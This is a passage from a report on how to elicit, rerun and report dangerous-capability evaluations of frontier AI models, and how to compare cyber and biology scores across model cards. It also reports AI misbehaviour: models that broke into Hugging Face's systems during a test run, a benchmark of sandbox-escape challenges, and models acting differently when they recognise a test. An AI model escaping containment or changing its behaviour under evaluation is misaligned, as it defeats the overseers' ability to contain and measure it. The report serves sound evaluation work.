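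Lowering the effort or token budget reduces the score without making the target more realistic or showing whether defenders would notice the attack. It is better to keep the high settings and remove help that an attacker wouldn't have, such as correctness feedback on open-ended expert questions. The developer can then assess safeguards and defenses separately.

The highest score can also understate the risk, since real attackers may have months to improve their prompts and tools.

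### Are the larger tests too expensive?

The cost objection is more serious for outside testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that sharply rising computing costs are straining evaluators' budgets, and that some evaluators now get much less time to study a model before its release. AISI itself warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

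Testers can use less compute by starting with small budgets. If the model in the example had scored 25% with 2 million tokens, it would already have crossed the threshold. A score of 5% would not show whether the model could cross it with more tokens, so the tester would try larger budgets, starting with the tasks that failed. The EU Code allows this approach, since it calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and accepts less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule the risk out.

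The median attempt by GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours. A tester can run many attempts at once, but paying for more servers won't necessarily make any one attempt finish sooner. If access to the model ends before the attempts finish, the tester should report the score as a lower bound and not claim that the model lacks the ability.

Powerful agents also need secure test environments. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a run of ExploitGym. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, network controls and monitoring. Testers who can't contain an agent safely shouldn't run it at high settings, but testing it only at lower settings leaves its maximum capability unknown.

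### When to test again

A fall in token prices doesn't change a model's score at a given number of tokens, so the developer can reuse the old capability curve and work out who can now afford each point on it. The developer needs new runs when attackers can afford more tokens than the curve covers. If the price in AISI's example halved, $10 would buy up to 100 million tokens, but the measurements would stop at 50 million.

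A stronger mode may need a new test even if the underlying model hasn't changed. On September 29, less than four weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. These agents can work for longer than an ordinary session and may use their tokens differently, so results for the original product might not apply to them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if those changes mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of improvements in elicitation or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of how much better its training had become.

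Under the EU Code, developers must run lighter tests at suitable trigger points, which they can define by inference compute as well as by time or training compute. They must also do a full reassessment if they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. One of the Code's examples is a material change in capabilities from an increase in inference compute. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but it is unclear whether a mode that only uses more inference compute would count.

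Testers can avoid some reruns by checking what the new mode does. If it only raises the token limit from 10 million to 50 million, an existing curve up to 50 million covers it. If it runs ten independent copies and a program picks out any success, the tester can estimate the result from earlier attempts, provided there were at least ten per task. If the agents share what they find or divide up the work, the tester needs new runs, because earlier attempts can't be used to estimate how well the agents cooperate.

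A small test may be enough to decide whether a full one is necessary. Suppose the original mode solved 6 of 50 tasks (12%) with one attempt each, and the new mode needs at least 10 successes to reach the 20% threshold. The tester can first run the new mode on the 44 tasks that the original mode failed. If it solves three or fewer, it can't reach 10 even if it solves all of the other six. If it solves four or more, the tester should run the full set with several attempts per task.

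## Recording the settings and comparing model cards

A score of 43% on a cyber test could be the average of five attempts at every task, or the best of 30 attempts at an easier subset. Readers can tell these apart only if the developer publishes the settings, and developers often leave some out. *Evaluation Cards* describes a project that collects published results from AI benchmarks of all kinds, and reports on the project's website that 78% of these results lack at least one setup detail needed to rerun the test exactly. The most common omissions are the limit on output length (missing from 77%) and sampling settings such as temperature (76%).

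### What a card should state

The table shows a complete record for an invented capture-the-flag test.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Release candidate of June 3, helpful-only version |
| Safeguards and refusals | Filters off; the model refused in 4 of 355 attempts, which count as failures |
| Reasoning effort | Max, chosen after a sweep of all five levels |
| Thinking budget and cap per call | No thinking budget; 128,000 tokens per call; 0.2% of calls hit the cap |
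| Total token budget | 50 million per attempt, no time or turn limit; 40% of attempts hit the cap |
| Compaction | Summary whenever the conversation passes 130,000 tokens |
| Tools | Linux command line, no internet access |
| Attempts | Five per task, each in a new copy of the environment |
| Scoring rule | Average over attempts (pass@1), with pass@5 alongside |
| Correctness feedback | None; one submission per attempt |
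| Tasks | All 71 in version 2 of the set |
| Result and uncertainty | 43%, with a 95% interval of 34% to 52% |

Reporting the number of refusals and capped attempts takes only a few words and helps readers judge how far the 43% may fall below the model's best possible score.

The model's name alone doesn't identify which variant was tested. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with OpenAI's external filters off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A raw score labeled only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore measure the model's ability on this test, or it could be zero because the variant refused every request.

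One model can also have two names. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. A difference between their scores on a hacking test would mostly come from the safeguards.

### The STREAM standard

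STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers many of the same topics. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the developer built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

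For elicitation, developers should state the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test, and describe the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. For performance, they should report representative statistics such as the mean or maximum, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under alternative conditions. A curve of scores across effort levels would be one such result.

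STREAM's summary checklist doesn't name reasoning effort, token budgets or compaction, which fall under elicitation techniques. A developer could describe its prompts and tools carefully and still leave out the limit that stopped most attempts. Developers who follow STREAM should list each of these settings separately.

Under STREAM, developers should also state what results would prove a conclusion wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

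Some details of a biological test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing a statement from that body in the model card. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold some test questions, but it is rarely a reason to withhold effort levels, token budgets or the number of attempts.

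A high STREAM rating doesn't mean that a test was good, because the standard covers only how the test is reported. A developer could run a test with far too small a budget and still get a high rating by describing it fully, though readers would then be able to see the problem.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) applies STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked, so the developers could improve by copying one another. All three were weak at providing examples of test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions.

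### What developers publish

The table shows what five developers have published about particular cyber or biology tests of 2025 and 2026 models, and what is missing or makes the results hard to compare.

| Developer | Model and test | Published details | Gap or limit on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench | 41 flaws, five attempts, tools, scoring rule | No token budget, compaction rule or confidence interval in the text |
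| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, VCT | 322 questions, scoring rule, raw and refusal-adjusted scores | No effort level, number of attempts or confidence interval in the text |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, CyBench | 35 challenges, default effort, no thinking | Five of the 40 challenges left out; thinking off |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, some biology tests | Pass@5 | Not comparable with single-attempt averages |
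| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, chemical and biological tests | Benchmark results | Weak on elicitation conditions and example questions |
| Meta | Code World Model, agentic cyber tests | Pass@10, temperature for each model | Temperature differs between models |
| Meta | Code World Model, LAB-Bench | Average score, at most five tool calls per question | Tool limit may hide gains from searching |
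| xAI | Grok 4.20, CyBench | Single-agent score | No result for the multi-agent mode |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, biology tests | Single-agent scores | No result for the multi-agent mode |

How much a missing setting matters depends on the score. The missing token budget hardly matters for Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, but it would matter a great deal for a score of 40%.

Readers can sometimes work out a missing detail from the score. OpenAI reports 55.78% for Astra on VCT, where each of the 322 answers is marked right or wrong. One full run could give 179 right answers (55.59%) or 180 (55.90%), but nothing in between. OpenAI must therefore have averaged several runs, unless it left out some questions. Five is the smallest number of full runs that fits both the raw score and the refusal-adjusted score of 63.11%.

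Developers also change the set of tests between cards, which can make comparison impossible. For Astra, OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag set and another cyber benchmark because models had nearly mastered them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests that informed its threshold decisions separately from "additional informational assessments". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several new exploratory tests. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test is based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Readers can't compare GPT-6.2 with an older model on such a test until somebody runs the older model on it too.

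Even when the tests stay the same, a change in refusals can look like a change in ability. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that scores on the biology tests for the High threshold fell slightly. OpenAI had also adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. A reader would need the number of refusals on each test to tell whether the models knew less or refused more.

Descriptions of results can also seem to conflict. OpenAI calls its GPT-5.6 results at maximum effort an upper bound and its Astra results a lower bound. Both can be right if "upper bound" refers only to effort levels and "lower bound" allows for better scaffolds and longer runs.

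### CyBench across Claude models

Claude models have published CyBench scores from at least three different setups.

| Claude model | Tester | Challenges | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US AISI and UK AISI | 40 | 29.8% pass@1, 35% pass@10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Kassianik and colleagues | 39 | 74.4%, average of three attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 35 | Solved every challenge |

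These results show that Mythos Preview can solve far more of CyBench than Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. Even if it had failed all five challenges that Anthropic left out, it would have solved 35 of 40, or 87.5%, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 35% at least once in ten attempts. But CyBench is public, and the newer model's training data may have included solutions, so the size of the gap is weaker evidence about how the two models would do on new challenges.

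The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less clear. Opus 4.8 solved an average of 29 of the 39 challenges. On a 35-challenge subset, its score would be between 71% and 83%, depending on which four challenges the tester removed. Mythos Preview would still be at least 17 percentage points ahead. But Kassianik and colleagues capped spending on each run, and Opus 4.8's score was still rising steeply near the cap. The difference in budgets could explain much of the gap, so we can't use these figures to rank the models by ability.

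The number of attempts can also create a false trend between cards. Suppose the model in one Claude card had 30 attempts per challenge and the model in a later card had ten. Their pass@1 figures are comparable, but the older model's pass@30 is not comparable with the newer model's pass@10. A challenge that a model solves 3% of the time has a pass@30 of 60% but a pass@10 of only 26%, so the newer model could look worse without being any less capable. If Anthropic published the number of successes for each challenge in the older card, readers could calculate pass@10 for both models.

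A pass@30 from an older model's card can be compared with a pass@1 from a newer model's card only when the pass@30 is lower and both scores come from the same challenges. The newer model is then ahead, because the older model's pass@1 can't exceed its pass@30.

### ExploitBench across OpenAI and Anthropic models

Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench directly with the score in the GPT-5.6 Sol card would overstate the improvement. Between the two cards, OpenAI changed the scoring rule to match the public leaderboard more closely and updated the software that runs the test, and it found that these changes slightly increased scores overall.

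A small change to the rule can have this effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model takes full control of the target, but the grader records only 13 of the 16 intermediate abilities. A rule that counts only recorded abilities gives 81% for that flaw. The rule in Astra's card gives 100%, because full control now earns credit for all 16.

Readers should therefore compare Sol and Astra only under the new rule. They should also check which version of Sol OpenAI used. In the GPT-5.6 preview card, OpenAI warns that comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. The Astra card has a similar warning.

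On OpenAI's second version of the benchmark, built from recent flaws, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. According to noze, Astra's score fell from 100% on the original benchmark to 39% on the new one. Memorization may not explain the whole 61-point drop, because the new flaws may also be harder to exploit.

The two percentages may measure different things. The 100% pools five attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI describes the results on recent flaws as rates of full code execution. If those rates are averages per attempt, a model that took control of each target in two of five attempts would score 100% on the original benchmark and 40% on the new one, even if it had memorized nothing.

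Astra and Anthropic's models also had different numbers of attempts. Astra took full control on all 41 flaws with five attempts at each, while Claude Mythos Preview did so on 18 with three attempts and 21 with up to six. With five attempts, Mythos Preview might therefore have taken full control on 18 to 21 flaws (44% to 51%), still far behind Astra.

Astra's lead on this benchmark is real, but Astra may have been trained on more published exploits for these flaws than Mythos Preview, which is five months older. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better Astra is at exploiting unfamiliar flaws. Anthropic has since reported ExploitBench results for Mythos 5.1, which is closer to Astra in age. Whether those results can be fairly compared with Astra's depends on how many attempts Anthropic pooled and whether full control earned credit for all 16 abilities.

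News reports often lose these details. Mythos Preview's 21 successes combine runs with and without reminders, which the scaffold sent automatically, but the AI news site tokenfeed attributed all 21 to runs with "occasional human nudges".

### Comparing two cards

A reader can compare two published scores in four steps:

1. **Match the benchmark version.** Check the number of tasks, the subset, the date and any changes to the tools or internet access.
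2. **Match the scoring rule.** Check how many attempts count, whether partial progress earns credit and how the developer treated refusals.
3. **Match the budget.** Compare total tokens, caps on single calls, time limits and compaction.
4. **Match the effort.** Compare the measured number of reasoning tokens as well as the names of the levels.

The reader should check the benchmark first, because adjusting the budget or effort can't make scores on different tasks comparable. When settings differ, the reader should work out which model the difference favors. The table gives the usual direction.

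| Difference in the setup | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tester leaves out the hardest tasks | Higher |
| More attempts, with one success enough | Higher |
| Credit for partial progress | Higher |
| Refusals count as successes | Higher |
| Tasks public before the model's training ended | Higher |
| Larger token budget | Higher or unchanged |
| Higher effort | Usually higher |
| Safeguards active | Lower |

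If every difference in settings favors the model that scored lower, the ranking holds. For example, if model A scores 60% on pass@1 and model B scores 50% on pass@10 on the same tasks, A is ahead, because B's pass@1 can't be higher than 50%. If A's 60% is pass@10 and B's 50% is pass@1, the reader can't rank them without more information.

Differences between test setups can also affect scores in opposite directions, as they do for ExploitGym. For Astra, OpenAI removed the time limits it had set for GPT-5.6 but used an updated version of the benchmark that keeps the agent offline and blocks it from installing software during a run. Removing the time limits could have raised Astra's score, and the new restrictions could have lowered it. Readers can't tell from the two cards which effect was larger. OpenAI's direct comparison of Astra and Sol in the Astra card is more useful, and Astra did better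 in it.

A new grader can make scores incomparable even when the tasks and the model's work stay the same. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in two JavaScript engines. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used the public grader, which checks whether the model's proof triggers the intended flaw. OpenAI later found that this grader couldn't reliably trace a crash to its cause, which limited how high scores could go. For the Astra card, OpenAI added an agent that audits the model's work. Part of any gain between the two cards could therefore come from the new grader.

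After matching the settings, the reader should check whether chance could explain the difference in scores. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that isolate AI agents. Astra solved 10 of them (45%) and Sol solved one (5%). A standard 95% interval runs from about 27% to 65% for Astra and from 1% to 22% for Sol. Astra's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. If Sol had solved six, the intervals would overlap heavily and there would be little basis for ranking the two.

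### Testing every model in one setup

Outside evaluators can avoid many of these problems by running all the models themselves, with the same tasks, tools and scoring rule. In July 2026, the UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a chart of ExploitBench results for Kimi K3 and other models, with 95% confidence intervals.

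The intervals matter because ExploitBench has only 41 flaws. If each flaw counts as one success or failure, a model that succeeds on half of them has a margin of error of about 15 points. Readers should also compare only the models on the chart, because NIST describes the results as success rates, while OpenAI's ExploitBench score includes partial credit. Adding Astra's 100% could make the gap look larger than it is.

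Using a common setup also prevents changes to a benchmark's tasks from affecting a comparison between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* included results on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware in which the model isn't told where to look. When Irregular later assessed GPT-6 Astra, it compared both models on the same snapshot of that benchmark. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

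| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The breakdown shows that Astra's largest gain was on easy challenges, which the totals alone would not show. Sol's success rate hardly varied among the easy, medium and hard groups, so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for a model.

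A shared setup can still favor one model. In tokenfeed's account of ExploitBench, reminders from the scaffold raised GPT-5.5's average from 4.30 to 5.51 of the 16 abilities, but Mythos Preview's only from 9.55 to 9.90. The reminders therefore cut Mythos Preview's lead from 5.25 abilities to 4.39, even though both models got the same treatment in each comparison. An evaluator can check for this by running each model in both the common scaffold and the one that suits it best.

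A fault in the environment can also affect every model at once. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the router error on Zero Energy gave all three models the same head start, so it is unlikely to explain why both Astra models succeeded and Sol failed.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Giving both models the same prompt would not remove the difference. Evaluators can search the transcripts for signs that a model suspects a test, but a model may not write its suspicion down.

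Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for the right version of the model and enough time to test it. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, received updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report a week later. OpenAI released the model on November 17. With so little time, an evaluator may have to run some tests on the early version and others on an updated one, so it should state the version beside each score.
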